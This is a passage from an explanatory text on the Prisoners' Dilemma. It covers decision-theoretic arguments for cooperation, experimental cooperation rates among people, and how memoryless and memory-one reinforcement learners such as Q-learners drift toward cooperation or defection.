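A weaker version of the argument needs only partial similarity. Suppose that whichever action I choose, the other player makes the same choice with probability r, and that I treat my choice as evidence of theirs. Then

- cooperating pays rR + (1 − r)S = 3r on average;
- defecting pays rP + (1 − r)T = 5 − 4r on average.

Cooperating is better if 3r > 5 − 4r, which means r > 5/7 (about 0.71). For any Prisoners' Dilemma, the threshold is (T − S)/(T − S + R − P).

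| r | Cooperating | Defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 5/7 | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |

R − P does matter in this calculation, because the more the players lose by both defecting rather than both cooperating, the less similar they have to be. In the donation game the threshold is (b + c)/2b, which approaches 1/2 as the cost of cooperating, c, becomes small compared with the benefit, b.

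Whether I should cooperate depends on how much my partner's chance of cooperating changes with my choice, so r should not be confused with the share of games in which the players match. Two people who each cooperate nine times in ten, independently of each other, match 82% of the time, which is well above 5/7. But if I defect, my partner still cooperates with probability 0.9, and I can expect 4.6 points instead of the 2.7 I would expect from cooperating.

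#### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher David Lewis argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that the dilemma is a version of Newcomb's problem. In that problem, you can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one that contains $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if they predicted that you would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Taking both boxes gives you $1,000 more whatever the predictor did. But people who take only the closed box usually get $1 million, while people who take both usually get just the $1,000.

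This becomes a Prisoners' Dilemma if each player's cooperation puts $1 million in the other's closed box. Cooperating means leaving your $1,000 behind, and defecting means taking it. The payoffs are T = $1,001,000, R = $1,000,000, P = $1,000 and S = 0. A partner who thinks as you do takes the place of the predictor, because your choice is good evidence of theirs. The threshold is only 0.5005, so the partner's choice needs to match yours only slightly more often than a coin toss would. Lewis concluded that problems of this kind are common, since people often deal with others who resemble them. Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez have argued that the two puzzles differ in important ways.

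Evidential decision theory recommends cooperating above the threshold, because it weights each outcome by how likely it is given that you choose the action. Causal decision theory weights each outcome only by how likely your action would be to bring it about. If the prisoners can't influence each other, the chance q that the partner cooperates is the same whatever you do, and defecting is better by 1 + q points. Lewis favored causal decision theory and thought both prisoners should defect.

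A causal reasoner can accept every number in the table above. Someone who defects against a near-copy with r = 0.9 should expect only 1.4 points, because their own defection is evidence that the copy has defected too. Had they cooperated, they would have had better evidence that the copy cooperated, but the copy's choice would have been the same and they would have scored a point or two less.

Evidential reasoners reply that among pairs of near-copies, cooperators score more points than defectors. Causal reasoners answer that those cooperators had more cooperative partners, and that among people with equally cooperative partners, defectors score more. Both statements are true, so the two sides disagree about which comparison should guide a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that both views still have committed defenders.

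The psychologist Ilan Fischer has used the same threshold to predict what people do. He varied how similar 215 undergraduates felt to their opponents. In a game with a threshold of 0.63, 33% cooperated if they felt little similarity and 59% if they felt a lot. With a threshold of 0.8, the figures were 25% and 34%. These results fit the evidential calculation, but people who feel similar to someone may also like them more, which would change the payoffs. Real twins cooperate more often than strangers do, but there is no sign that this is because they reason from their similarity.

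### Becoming a conditional cooperator

The philosopher David Gauthier agreed that defecting gives a higher payoff in a single encounter, and asked what kind of person does best. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), a straightforward maximizer always takes the action with the higher payoff. A constrained maximizer cooperates with people they expect to cooperate and defects against everyone else. If everyone's character were visible, constrained maximizers would each get 3 when they met. Straightforward maximizers would get only 1, because nobody would cooperate with them.

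Human characters are only partly visible, so Gauthier worked out how visible they need to be. Let f be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. Two of them recognise each other and cooperate with probability p, and a straightforward maximizer fools one of them with probability e. In all other meetings both players defect. With our payoffs,

- a constrained maximizer earns 1 + 2fp − (1 − f)e on average;
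- a straightforward maximizer earns 1 + 4fe on average.

Suppose that half the population are constrained maximizers and that they recognise each other 80% of the time. If straightforward maximizers fool them 20% of the time, constrained maximizers earn 1.7 and straightforward maximizers earn 1.4. If straightforward maximizers fool them 40% of the time, constrained maximizers earn less than straightforward maximizers, 1.6 compared with 1.8.

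The calculation shows that having the disposition can benefit me, but not that acting on it is rational. Once my partner has decided to trust me, defecting gives me 5 and cooperating gives me 3. Gauthier held that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is also rational to do what it requires. Parfit disagreed, because it can be rational to make yourself irrational. For example, someone facing a violent robber might sensibly take a drug that makes them indifferent to threats, but what they do under its influence is still irrational.

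If two conditional cooperators meet and each does whatever the other does, both could cooperate or both could defect, and their rule doesn't determine which. The philosopher Peter Danielson wrote programs that avoid this problem and cooperate with their own copies. He also found a rule that outperforms Gauthier's, in which a player cooperates only if the other player's cooperation depends on its own. That rule gets 5 instead of 3 against someone who cooperates unconditionally, which is a problem for Gauthier's claim to have derived a moral disposition from self-interest.

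Gauthier's idea works better as advice to someone who designs an agent. A designer can fix the agent's disposition in advance and make it visible, as with programs that read each other's code. But then the other player's choice depends on that disposition, so the second premise is false and the players are no longer in the ordinary one-shot game.

### How often people cooperate

Sally (1995), in *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, analysed 35 years of published experiments and found that pure self-interest usually failed to explain the results. Cooperation averaged 47.4% across 37 studies and ranged from 5% to 96.9%. These studies include repeated games and games in which players could talk, so the average is not the cooperation rate for one-shot games.

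Larger collections have the same limitation. Yuan and colleagues (2022), in the supplement to *Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?*, pooled 511 American studies of Prisoners' Dilemmas and public goods games from 1956 to 2017, with 63,342 participants. Estimated cooperation rose from 38% to 46% over that period, according to Discover's *Study Shows Cooperation Among Strangers Is Increasing*. In the main analysis, cooperation did not differ reliably between one-shot and repeated games once the researchers controlled for other features of the studies.

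*Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018), the most relevant meta-analysis for the one-shot game, covers 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants. Mengel compared temptation, (T − R)/T, with risk, (P − S)/P, and found that risk best explained the differences in cooperation between one-shot games. In an article for LSE, Mengel concluded that people usually fail to cooperate because they worry about being exploited, and much less because they are greedy.

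*The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) re-examines the 73 games in Mengel's data that people played once or with randomly changing partners. Only 36 of these met both T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S. In these games the estimated effect of risk shrank by more than four fifths and was no longer distinguishable from zero, although with so few games a real effect would be easy to miss.

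Gächter and colleagues then ran their own experiments, all with games that met both conditions. The participants were anonymous, played for money, saw the actions under the neutral labels A and B, and learned nothing about others' choices until the end.

| Participants | Games per person | Cooperation rate, by game |
|---|---|---|
| 62 in a preliminary laboratory experiment | 15 | 37–77% |
| 162 students | 8 | 28–49% |
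| 160 online workers | 8 | 40–60% |
| 1,609 online workers | 1 | 47–64% |

The last row is the clearest evidence on one-shot play, because each person made a single choice and could not learn from earlier games or compare payoffs across games. About half of these people cooperated, although defecting would have earned them more money.

Cooperation rose with (R − P)/R in every experiment, though the effect was weaker for the 160 online workers. Among the 1,609 people who played once, cooperation was about 7 percentage points higher when this ratio was 0.6 than when it was 0.2. A player who only wants money should ignore R − P. Someone who cares about the pair's total, reasons as part of a team, or treats their own choice as evidence of the other player's would respond to it, so we can't tell from this finding which of these explains the players' behavior.

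In the same experiment, people who were certain that their partner would cooperate were about 57 percentage points more likely to cooperate than people who were certain that their partner would defect. Many participants may be conditional cooperators who want to treat others as others treat them. But the influence could also run the other way. The social scientists John Orbell and Robyn Dawes proposed that people predict what others will do partly from what they themselves are inclined to do, which would lead cooperators to expect cooperation.

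Concern for the total payoff cannot fully explain cooperation either. In *Heuristics guide the implementation of social preferences in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, Capraro, Jordan and Rand (2014) let people choose how much to cooperate, with full cooperation producing the highest total. More people cooperated fully as the benefit grew relative to the cost, but a substantial group always chose exactly half.

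These experiments refute the claim that people always maximise their own money. They don't show that cooperators are irrational, because the experimenters controlled the payments but not the participants' preferences. For a participant who cares enough about the other player's earnings, cooperating may be the best action. The experiments also can't show that cooperating is rational in a true Prisoners' Dilemma, since we don't know how many participants had preferences that made the game one.

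Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky avoided part of this problem in *Thinking Through Uncertainty* (1992). Students in their study played one-shot games and sometimes learned the other player's choice before making their own. They cooperated 3% of the time when they knew the other had defected, 16% when they knew the other had cooperated, and 37% when they didn't know. So in at least 18% of cases, students cooperated without knowing the other's choice but would have defected if they had learned it, whichever it was. Concern for the other player's earnings can't explain this, because those earnings were the same whether or not the student knew the other's choice. By Binmore's standard, these students really were in a Prisoners' Dilemma and took a dominated action. An evidential reasoner might do the same, because my choice can be evidence of yours only while I don't know what you chose.

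## What learners without memory do

People may have reasons to cooperate in a one-shot game that a learning agent lacks, because the agent responds only to its reward. Suppose two such agents play thousands of rounds with policies that ignore earlier rounds. Let p be Row's probability of cooperating and q Column's.

### Two gradients

With the original table, Row's average payoff is

3pq + 0·p(1 − q) + 5(1 − p)q + 1·(1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p + 4q − pq

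A gradient is the rate at which a quantity changes as one of its inputs increases. The gradient of Row's payoff with respect to p is −(1 + q), the negative of the advantage of defecting. It lies between −2 and −1, so Row gains by cooperating less, whatever Column does.

The pair's total payoff is 2 + 3p + 3q − 2pq, and its gradient in p is 3 − 2q. This lies between 1 and 3, so the pair always gains if Row cooperates more. Row's own gradient has the opposite sign at every combination of policies, and for learners this is the conflict between individual and group rationality. The two gradients differ by 4 − q, which is the effect of Row's cooperation on Column's payoff and is not included in Row's own gradient.

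A gradient learner repeatedly changes its policy by a small multiple of the gradient. In the table below, both agents start at p = 0.5 and the multiple is 0.1. Each agent's p stops at 0 or 1 because it is a probability.

| Updates | p and q, each following its own payoff | Payoff each | p and q, each following the total | Payoff each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 1.93 | 0.7 | 2.61 |
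| 2 | 0.215 | 1.60 | 0.86 | 2.84 |
| 3 | 0.094 | 1.27 | 0.988 | 2.99 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

In the first update, Row's own change would have raised its payoff from 2.25 to 2.475 if Column had stayed at 0.5. But Column made the same change, which lowered that payoff by about 0.55. Smaller steps only delay full defection. With a multiple of 0.01, the agents reach it in 41 updates instead of four.

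### Replicator dynamics and no-regret learning

Biologists use a similar equation for populations. In replicator dynamics, each individual always plays the same action, and an action's share of the population grows if it earns more than the average. If a share x of the population cooperates, cooperators earn 3x and defectors earn 1 + 4x, so

rate of change of x = −x(1 − x)(1 + x)

In a population that starts with 99% cooperators, their share falls to half after 2.5 units of time and to 1% after about 6.6. A population with no defectors would stay that way, but a few defectors are enough to start the decline.

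The same equation can describe a single agent learning. Suppose that after each round, Row moves its policy towards the action it just took, by a distance proportional to the payoff. This reinforces both actions, but D more strongly because its payoff is higher, and on average p changes in proportion to −p(1 − p)(1 + q). Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, credit Börgers and Sarin (1997) with connecting reinforcement learning to evolutionary game theory.

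An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round, given the moves its partner actually made. A no-regret learning algorithm guarantees that average regret per round shrinks towards zero, whatever the partner does. In the Prisoners' Dilemma, an agent earns at least 1 point less by cooperating in a round than it would have by defecting, so an agent that cooperates in 30% of rounds has an average regret of at least 0.3. The share of rounds in which a no-regret learner cooperates must therefore also shrink towards zero.

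If two agents cooperate for 100 rounds, each earns 300 points, 200 more than if both had defected. Yet each has a regret of 200, because defecting against those same 100 cooperative moves would have earned 500. The regret calculation holds the partner's moves fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that the partner would have stopped cooperating in response.

### How Q-learners drift back to cooperation

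Q-learning is the exception. Its agents sometimes cooperate for long periods even though defecting is dominant and they remember nothing about earlier rounds except through their estimates of the two actions. The full update rule is

Q(a) ← (1 − α) · Q(a) + α · (r + γ · max Q)

where γ is the discount factor and max Q is the agent's higher estimate, standing in for future rewards. With only one situation, this term is the same whichever action the agent has just taken, so it doesn't change which action is really better.

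Most of the studies below use ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent picks an action at random in a fraction ε of rounds. If ε = 0.1, it plays the action it estimates to be worse in about one round out of 20.

The following example has a learning rate α of 0.1 and ignores future rewards. Both agents have been cooperating, so they value C at 3, and they value D at 2.9. In round 1, Row happens to explore by playing D. After that, both agents take the action with the higher estimate.

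| Round | Row, Column | Row's estimates of C and D afterwards | Column's estimates of C and D afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D, C | 3, 3.11 | 2.7, 2.9 |
| 2 | D, D | 3, 2.90 | 2.7, 2.71 |
| 3 | C, D | 2.7, 2.90 | 2.7, 2.94 |
| 4 | D, D | 2.7, 2.71 | 2.7, 2.75 |
| 5 | D, D | 2.7, 2.54 | 2.7, 2.57 |
| 6 | C, C | 2.73, 2.54 | 2.73, 2.57 |

Row gets 5 for defecting alone, so its estimate of D rises above its estimate of C. Column gets 0 for cooperating alone and switches to D in the next round. Mutual defection then gives each agent only 1 point, which quickly lowers both agents' estimates of D. Their estimates of C stay at 2.7 because an agent updates only the estimate of the action it just took. Cooperating with a defector earns 0, but their estimates of C come mostly from rounds in which the partner cooperated. By round 6, both agents estimate C higher than D and cooperate again.

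Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The agents explore independently, but their payoffs depend on both actions, so their estimates tend to rise and fall together. As a result, they play the same action as each other too often to learn what happens when their actions differ.

Banchio and Mantegazza study a public goods game for two players with $2 each, in which the pot is multiplied by a factor g between 1 and 2. It is also a donation game with a cost c = 2 − g and a benefit b = g. The researchers approximate learning by a continuous process with very small and frequent updates, and assume that both agents start with the same estimates. Cooperation can then last only if the exploration rate is below

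1 − √(c/b)

The threshold is 18% if g = 1.2 and 67% if g = 1.8. Above it, the agents always end up preferring D. Below it, some initial estimates lead to defection, while others lead to a state in which C and D look equally good and the agents keep switching between them. For g = 1.8 and ε = 0.1, the formula predicts that they will prefer C 99% of the time. Simulations with a learning rate of 0.05 and high initial estimates also produced defection for low values of g and cycles of mostly cooperative play for high values.

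For the original table with T = 5, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 35%. R − P had no effect on the advantage of defecting, but it matters here. The more the agents gain by both cooperating instead of both defecting, the longer the estimate of C stays above the payoff for mutual defection.

### Updating both actions at the same speed

An agent that prefers C and explores with probability ε = 0.1 updates its estimate of C 19 times as often as its estimate of D. Banchio and Mantegazza attribute the coupling to this difference in speed. They prove that in any game where every player has a dominant strategy, agents of this general type learn to play their dominant strategies if they update all actions at the same speed and all keep exploring.

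An agent without memory can work out what its other action would have paid against its partner's actual move, and update its estimates for both actions after every round. In the Prisoners' Dilemma, D always pays 1 or 2 points more than C against the same move. The term for future rewards is the same in both updates, so it cancels out of the difference Q(C) − Q(D), which moves steadily towards a value between −2 and −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, an agent that starts out valuing C 3 points above D will prefer D within 14 rounds, whatever its partner does. Xu and Zhao (2024) prove in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* that agents that update this way need no exploration to reach mutual defection in a class of games that includes the Prisoners' Dilemma.

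Agents that see only their own payoffs can get a similar effect. EXP3, a no-regret algorithm, divides each payoff by the probability of the action that earned it, so a rarely tried action gets a larger update each time the agent tries it. Agents can also collect a long batch of rounds before each update, as in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), which almost guarantees that each batch includes both actions. With the original payoffs and ε = 0.1, if an agent plays a copy of itself this way, C's average payoff would be 1.95 lower than D's when both prefer C and 1.05 lower when both prefer D, so the agent learns to defect in either case.

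### What happens when exploration becomes rare

Boltzmann exploration is an alternative to ε-greedy exploration. The agent picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where Q is the action's estimated value and τ is the temperature. At low temperatures, the chance of trying the worse of two actions is roughly e^(−gap/τ), where the gap is the difference between their estimates. An agent therefore tries an action that looks slightly worse far more often than one that looks much worse.

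Waltman and Kaymak (2006), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning*, show that this can decide the outcome. They set the learning rate to 1, so each action's estimated value is the last payoff it gave, and let exploration approach zero. The agents then spend nearly all their time in mutual cooperation or mutual defection, and the outcome depends on which of these they leave more easily.

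- In mutual defection, each agent values C at S and D at P. If only one tries C, it gets S again and nothing changes. Both have to try it in the same round, which has a probability of about e^(−2(P − S)/τ).
- In mutual cooperation, each agent values C at R and D at P, since both were defecting the last time D paid anything. One agent trying D is enough to start a slide back to mutual defection. The probability that a given agent does so is about e^(−(R − P)/τ).

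Cooperation therefore wins if R − P > 2(P − S), and defection wins if the inequality is reversed. The temptation T doesn't appear, because the agents' estimates of D come from mutual defection. In the original table, both sides equal 2, and the agents cooperate a third of the time, because either can end cooperation but both have to act together to restart it.

Under ε-greedy exploration, cooperation disappears for all payoffs as ε approaches zero, so the size of the gap makes no difference. When both agents prefer D, the chance that they both try C in the same round is ε²/4. When both prefer C, the chance that at least one tries D is close to ε. For small ε, the agents therefore cooperate only about ε/4 of the time, or 0.25% at ε = 0.01.

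Dolgopolov (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma*, extends both results to any learning rate. Under ε-greedy exploration, defection always wins in the limit. Under Boltzmann exploration, a lower learning rate can mean that the agents have to try C together several times before it looks as good as D. Let z be the number of joint trials needed to raise the estimate of C from S to at least P. If both agents use the same learning rate and temperature, cooperation wins if

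2 · Σ [P − R + (1 − α)^k · (R − S)] < R − P, summing over k = 0, 1, ..., z − 1

The left side adds up the gaps that both agents have to overcome on the way. In the original table, one joint trial is enough if α is at least 1/3, and the two sides are then equal. At α = 0.2, the first trial raises the estimate of C only from 0 to 0.6, so the agents need a second one. The left side becomes 2 × 1 + 2 × 0.4 = 2.8, which is more than 2, so defection wins. For any payoffs, a low enough learning rate in even one agent leads to defection.

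Waltman and Kaymak also ran simulations of 500,000 rounds in which exploration gradually declined. The table shows how many runs out of 50 ended with both agents cooperating. The last game is the original game with every payoff doubled.

| T, R, P, S | Exploration | α = 0.05 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 1, 0 | Boltzmann | 48 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10, 9, 1, 0 | ε-greedy | 48 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
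| 10, 9, 2, 0 | Boltzmann | 1 | 50 | 49 | 49 |
| 10, 9, 2, 0 | ε-greedy | 13 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 10, 6, 2, 0 | Boltzmann | 0 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| 10, 6, 2, 0 | ε-greedy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dolgopolov's condition fits all the Boltzmann rows. In the second game, R − P is 7, and the left side of the condition rises from 4.4 at α = 0.2 to 11.4 at α = 0.05. That explains why nearly all the runs switch from cooperation at the higher rate to defection at the lower one. In the doubled version of the original table, the condition predicts defection at the two lower rates and a tie at the two higher ones.

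### Why the results seem to disagree

The ε-greedy rows fit the theory less well. Under the theory, defection should always win, but 48 of 50 runs of the first game ended in cooperation at the lowest learning rate. Banchio and Mantegazza also predict lasting cooperation under ε-greedy exploration when exploration is rare.

The theories differ in which quantity they let approach zero. Banchio and Mantegazza hold exploration fixed and shrink the learning rate, so that luck averages out and two agents that start with the same estimates keep them the same forever. Waltman and Kaymak, Dolgopolov, and Xu and Zhao hold the learning rate fixed, shrink exploration, and study where the agents spend their time over an unlimited number of rounds. With a fixed learning rate, luck eventually drives the agents' estimates apart. The agents may then fail to coordinate for so long that both value C at less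 than 1, the payoff from mutual defection, and defecting doesn't raise their estimates of C again.

*Q-learning with biased policy rules* (Compte 2023, later retitled *Learned Collusion*) measured how often agents escape mutual defection. The payoffs were T = 2.5, R = 2, P = 1 and S = −0.5, and both agents started out preferring D. At ε = 0.1, the chance of escaping within 10,000 rounds was zero for a learning rate of 0.1, 20% for 0.3 and 92% for 0.5. A high learning rate helps because a single lucky round of joint cooperation can then raise the estimate of C above 1, but it also makes cooperation easier to lose. Even with the best settings Compte tried, the agents earned 1.18 on average, compared with 2 for constant cooperation.

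In Banchio and Mantegazza's continuous model, agents in the trap never escape, because two agents never explore at the same moment. The model therefore predicts cooperation only for agents that start with favourable estimates. This may be why none of the ε-greedy runs with the doubled original payoffs ended in cooperation, although exploration eventually fell far below the 35% threshold. Waltman and Kaymak's agents started with completely random play, so they could learn to defect long before exploration fell that far.

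Xu and Zhao tested Banchio and Mantegazza's game with different settings and found that mutual defection eventually took over for a wide range of payoffs, even at g = 1.87, where the gain from defecting is small. The time this took rose steeply with g, so a simulation that stops early may show what looks like stable cooperation while the agents are still moving toward defection.

A high discount factor also slows this down. If γ = 0.99, mutual cooperation in the original table has a long-run value of 300 and mutual defection has a value of 100, instead of 3 and 1. Each round still changes the estimates by about the same amount, so they take far longer to fall to the level where the agents get stuck. In Xu and Zhao's simulations, lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.01 substantially reduced cooperation for g up to 1.6, although the continuous model predicts no effect.

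The learning rate has no consistent effect. Lower learning rates helped ε-greedy agents cooperate in Waltman and Kaymak's simulations, where the exploration rate was still about 0.7% at the end. When Xu and Zhao set the exploration rate to 0.001%, lowering the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.005 made cooperation harder to sustain. With so little exploration, the agents have time to settle after each exploratory move, so the approximation behind Banchio and Mantegazza's formula no longer holds.

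### Cooperation or estimation error?

Banchio and Mantegazza count spontaneous coupling as a form of collusion. To an outside observer, it looks the same as a deal between firms that punish each other for cheating but can't observe each other perfectly. This matters for companies that let learning algorithms set their prices.

However, these agents have no strategy of rewarding and punishing. Waltman and Kaymak point out that without memory, they cannot punish a defector, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium even if the game goes on forever. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) describes the partial cooperation of memoryless Q-learners as an artifact of the setting. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026) reports a similar dispute about agents that remember the previous round, in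 which some critics argue that apparent punishment may also be a by-product of learning.

Two changes to the set-up support the view that this is an error, because both lead the agents to defect, which an agent that had learned to value cooperation for its own sake would not do. The agents stop cooperating if they get accurate information about both actions. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) also shows that a Q-learner that keeps exploring learns to exploit a partner that always cooperates.

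But the error can raise a learner's score. In the worked example, Row earned 5 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 8 points over the five rounds that began with its defection, when continued cooperation would have earned it 15. Column's change of estimates had the same effect as a punishment, although Column had no policy of punishing. Row's estimate of C was wrong for a single round against a partner whose behaviour stays fixed, but it led Row back to cooperation, which earned more over several rounds against a partner that was also learning.

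The designer of such an agent could take advantage of this. Compte let each player add a small bonus to its agent's estimate of C when the agent chose an action. With no bonuses, each player earned 1.16 on average. A player who added a bonus of 0.02 earned 1.38 even if the other added nothing, and a bonus of 0.04 raised this to 1.45. So a designer who cares only about their own agent's payoff may have a reason to make it overvalue cooperation. But the bonus can be too large. When one agent had a bonus of 0.08 and the other had none, the agent without a bonus earned 1.89, and both cooperated in only 19% of rounds.

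## What learners do when the game is repeated and remembered

The Q-learners in the previous section could not respond to a defection, because their policies ignored earlier rounds. An agent that remembers the previous round can be in one of four situations: CC, CD, DC and DD, where the first letter is its own last move and the second is its partner's. Game theorists call a policy for these four situations a memory-one strategy. A Q-learner with this memory keeps eight estimates, one for each action in each situation, instead of two.

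If my partner remembers too, a defection may lose me more points in later rounds than the 1 or 2 it gains me now. This depends on my partner's strategy and on the discount factor γ, the weight of the next round relative to this one. We can also read γ as the chance that another round follows, so that the game lasts 1/(1 − γ) rounds on average.

### How patient the players have to be

Three strategies come up again and again in work on the repeated game.

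- Grim trigger cooperates until somebody defects, and then defects forever. An agent with one round of memory can play it by cooperating only after CC.
- Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move.
- Pavlov cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round, and defects if they made different moves. Its other name is win-stay, lose-shift, because it repeats a move that earned 5 or 3 and changes one that earned 1 or 0.

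A player who always cooperates with any of these strategies gets 3 in every round, for a total of 3/(1 − γ). The strategy sustains cooperation if no plan that includes a defection gives a higher total.

Against grim trigger, a player who defects gets 5 once and at most 1 in every later round, so defecting is worth at most 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good if γ is 1/2 or more.

Against tit-for-tat, a player who has defected can restore mutual cooperation by cooperating once, which earns 0 in that round. A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, with a discounted value of 5/(1 − γ²). Cooperating in every round is worth 3/(1 − γ), which is at least as much if 3(1 + γ) ≥ 5, or γ ≥ 2/3.

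Pavlov is the easiest to exploit. If the other player defects while Pavlov cooperates, Pavlov defects in the next round, and if the other player defects in that round too, Pavlov goes back to cooperating. A player who always defects therefore gets 5 and 1 alternately. This averages 3, the same as cooperating, but because the 5 comes first, defecting is worth more for every γ below 1.

| Partner's strategy | Smallest γ that sustains cooperation | T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 | T = 4 instead |
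|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | (T − R)/(T − P) | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tit-for-tat | the larger of (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S) | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Pavlov | (T − R)/(R − P) | 1 | 1/2 |

At γ = 0.6, for example, always cooperating earns 7.5 in the original table. Defecting against grim trigger earns 6.5, alternating against tit-for-tat earns 7.8, and always defecting against Pavlov earns 8.75. With T = 4 the game is a donation game, and the thresholds are c/b for grim trigger and tit-for-tat and c/(b − c) for Pavlov.

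### The last round and the folk theorem

Cooperation unravels if the players know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in that round, so both players defect. Their moves in the round before then have no effect on what follows, so they defect there as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Because of this argument, called backward induction, Nash granted that constant defection is the only equilibrium of a game with exactly a hundred rounds. The argument does not apply if each round might be followed by another, because it has to start from a known last round.

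Backward induction constrains simple learners less than it constrains people who can count the rounds. An agent that remembers only the previous round can't distinguish round 3 from round 100, so it can't learn to defect only in the last round.

When the game has no known end, it has many equilibria. According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any average payoffs that the game allows, as long as each player gets more than they could secure alone. In the original table, a player can always secure 1 by defecting. The players can therefore sustain mutual cooperation, which gives them 3 each, or take turns defecting, which gives them 2.5 each. There is even an equilibrium in which Row always cooperates and Column cooperates every other round. Row then averages 1.5 and Column 4, and Row accepts this because the alternative is permanent mutual defection.

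Always defecting also remains an equilibrium, however patient the players are. If my partner will defect whatever I do, I lose a point each time I cooperate and gain nothing later. Patience makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it, and we can't predict from equilibrium theory alone which equilibrium a pair of learners will reach. We also have to look at where they start and how they learn.

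The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied the repeated game by holding tournaments between computer programs, which Tesfatsion (2003) summarises in *Notes on Axelrod's Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma (IPD) Tournaments*. The first had fourteen entries plus a program that moved at random. Every program played 200 rounds against each of the others and against a copy of itself, and Axelrod ran the tournament five times to reduce the effect of chance. Tit-for-tat won, and it won again in a second tournament with sixty-two entries, although all the entrants knew the first tournament's results.

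Tit-for-tat can never outscore its partner in a match, since it defects only after the partner has. It won by scoring reasonably well with almost every other program, so its success depended partly on which programs people had entered. Those programs' strategies were written in advance, whereas a learner has to discover a strategy while its partner may also be changing.

### Q-learners against tit-for-tat and each other

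Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, separated these two difficulties. In some experiments a Q-learner played against tit-for-tat, and in others against another Q-learner. They varied how many past rounds the learners could see and how long they explored. They also compared lookup tables with recurrent neural networks, which can in principle retain information from any earlier round.

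Every learner found the best way to play against tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat never changes, so it is a stationary environment for a learner that remembers its own last move, and Q-learning provably works in such environments. With the original payoffs, the best reply is to always cooperate if the discount factor γ is above 2/3, to alternate between cooperating and defecting if γ is between 1/4 and 2/3, and to always defect if γ is below 1/4.

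All the learners had trouble playing against other learners. Each faced a partner whose behavior kept changing, and neither started with a policy designed to encourage cooperation, as tit-for-tat is. Learners that remembered more rounds, used lookup tables and explored for longer did best. A longer memory probably requires longer exploration, because the agent has to try both actions in every situation, and there are four situations when the table covers one round but 64 when it covers three.

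Waltman and Kaymak mention earlier experiments in which Q-learners with no memory always ended up defecting, so some memory seems to help learners cooperate. But Sandholm and Crites did not establish why a given pair of learners ends up cooperating or defecting.

### From always defecting to Pavlov

In *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Quentin Bertrand and colleagues show how Q-learners that remember one round can leave mutual defection without outside help.

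An agent that plays a copy of itself can settle on a policy only if, in each of the four situations, the policy picks the action with the higher long-run value. Only always defecting, grim trigger and Pavlov can meet this condition, and Pavlov meets it only if γ is above (T − R)/(R − P) and exploration is rare.

Tit-for-tat does not pass this test. Suppose my partner plays tit-for-tat and has just defected while I cooperated. If I also play tit-for-tat, I retaliate, and my payoffs then alternate between 5 and 0 forever. If I cooperate instead, we both go back to getting 3. With the original payoffs, cooperating is better whenever γ is above 2/3, and below 2/3 I would do better not to cooperate with tit-for-tat in the first place. A patient learner that faces tit-for-tat therefore learns to cooperate unconditionally rather than to play tit-for-tat.

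The experiments use T = 3.8, R = 3.6, P = 2 and S = 1.8, with γ = 0.6. Defecting gains a player only 0.2 per round, so Pavlov needs a γ of at least 0.125. At γ = 0.6, permanent mutual defection is worth 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5 and permanent mutual cooperation is worth 9. Alternating between the two is worth 6.5 if the next round is mutual defection.

The main theorem covers agents that never explore and that start by defecting in every situation. It requires that

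- the estimate for cooperating after DD starts between 5 and 6.5;
- the estimate for cooperating after CC starts between 6.5 and 9, and above the estimate for defecting after DD.

The following example meets these conditions with a learning rate of 0.1. After DD, the agents value C at 6 and D at 6.5. After CC, they value C at 7 and D at 7.5.

| Rounds | What both agents play | What changes |
|---|---|---|
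| 1–10 | D every time | After DD, the estimate for D falls from 6.5 to just under 6 |
| 11–18 | C and D in turn | After CC, the estimate for D falls from 7.5 to 6.94 |
| 19 onwards | C every time | After CC, the estimate for C rises from 7 towards 9 |

In the first ten rounds, the agents' estimate for mutual defection (DD) falls towards its true value of 5. Once it drops below 6, cooperating after DD looks better. The agents now cooperate after DD but still defect after CC, a policy that the paper calls lose-shift. They therefore alternate between CC and DD, which lowers the estimate for defecting after CC towards 6.5. When that estimate drops below 7, they start cooperating after CC too. They still defect after CD and DC, so their policy is now Pavlov.

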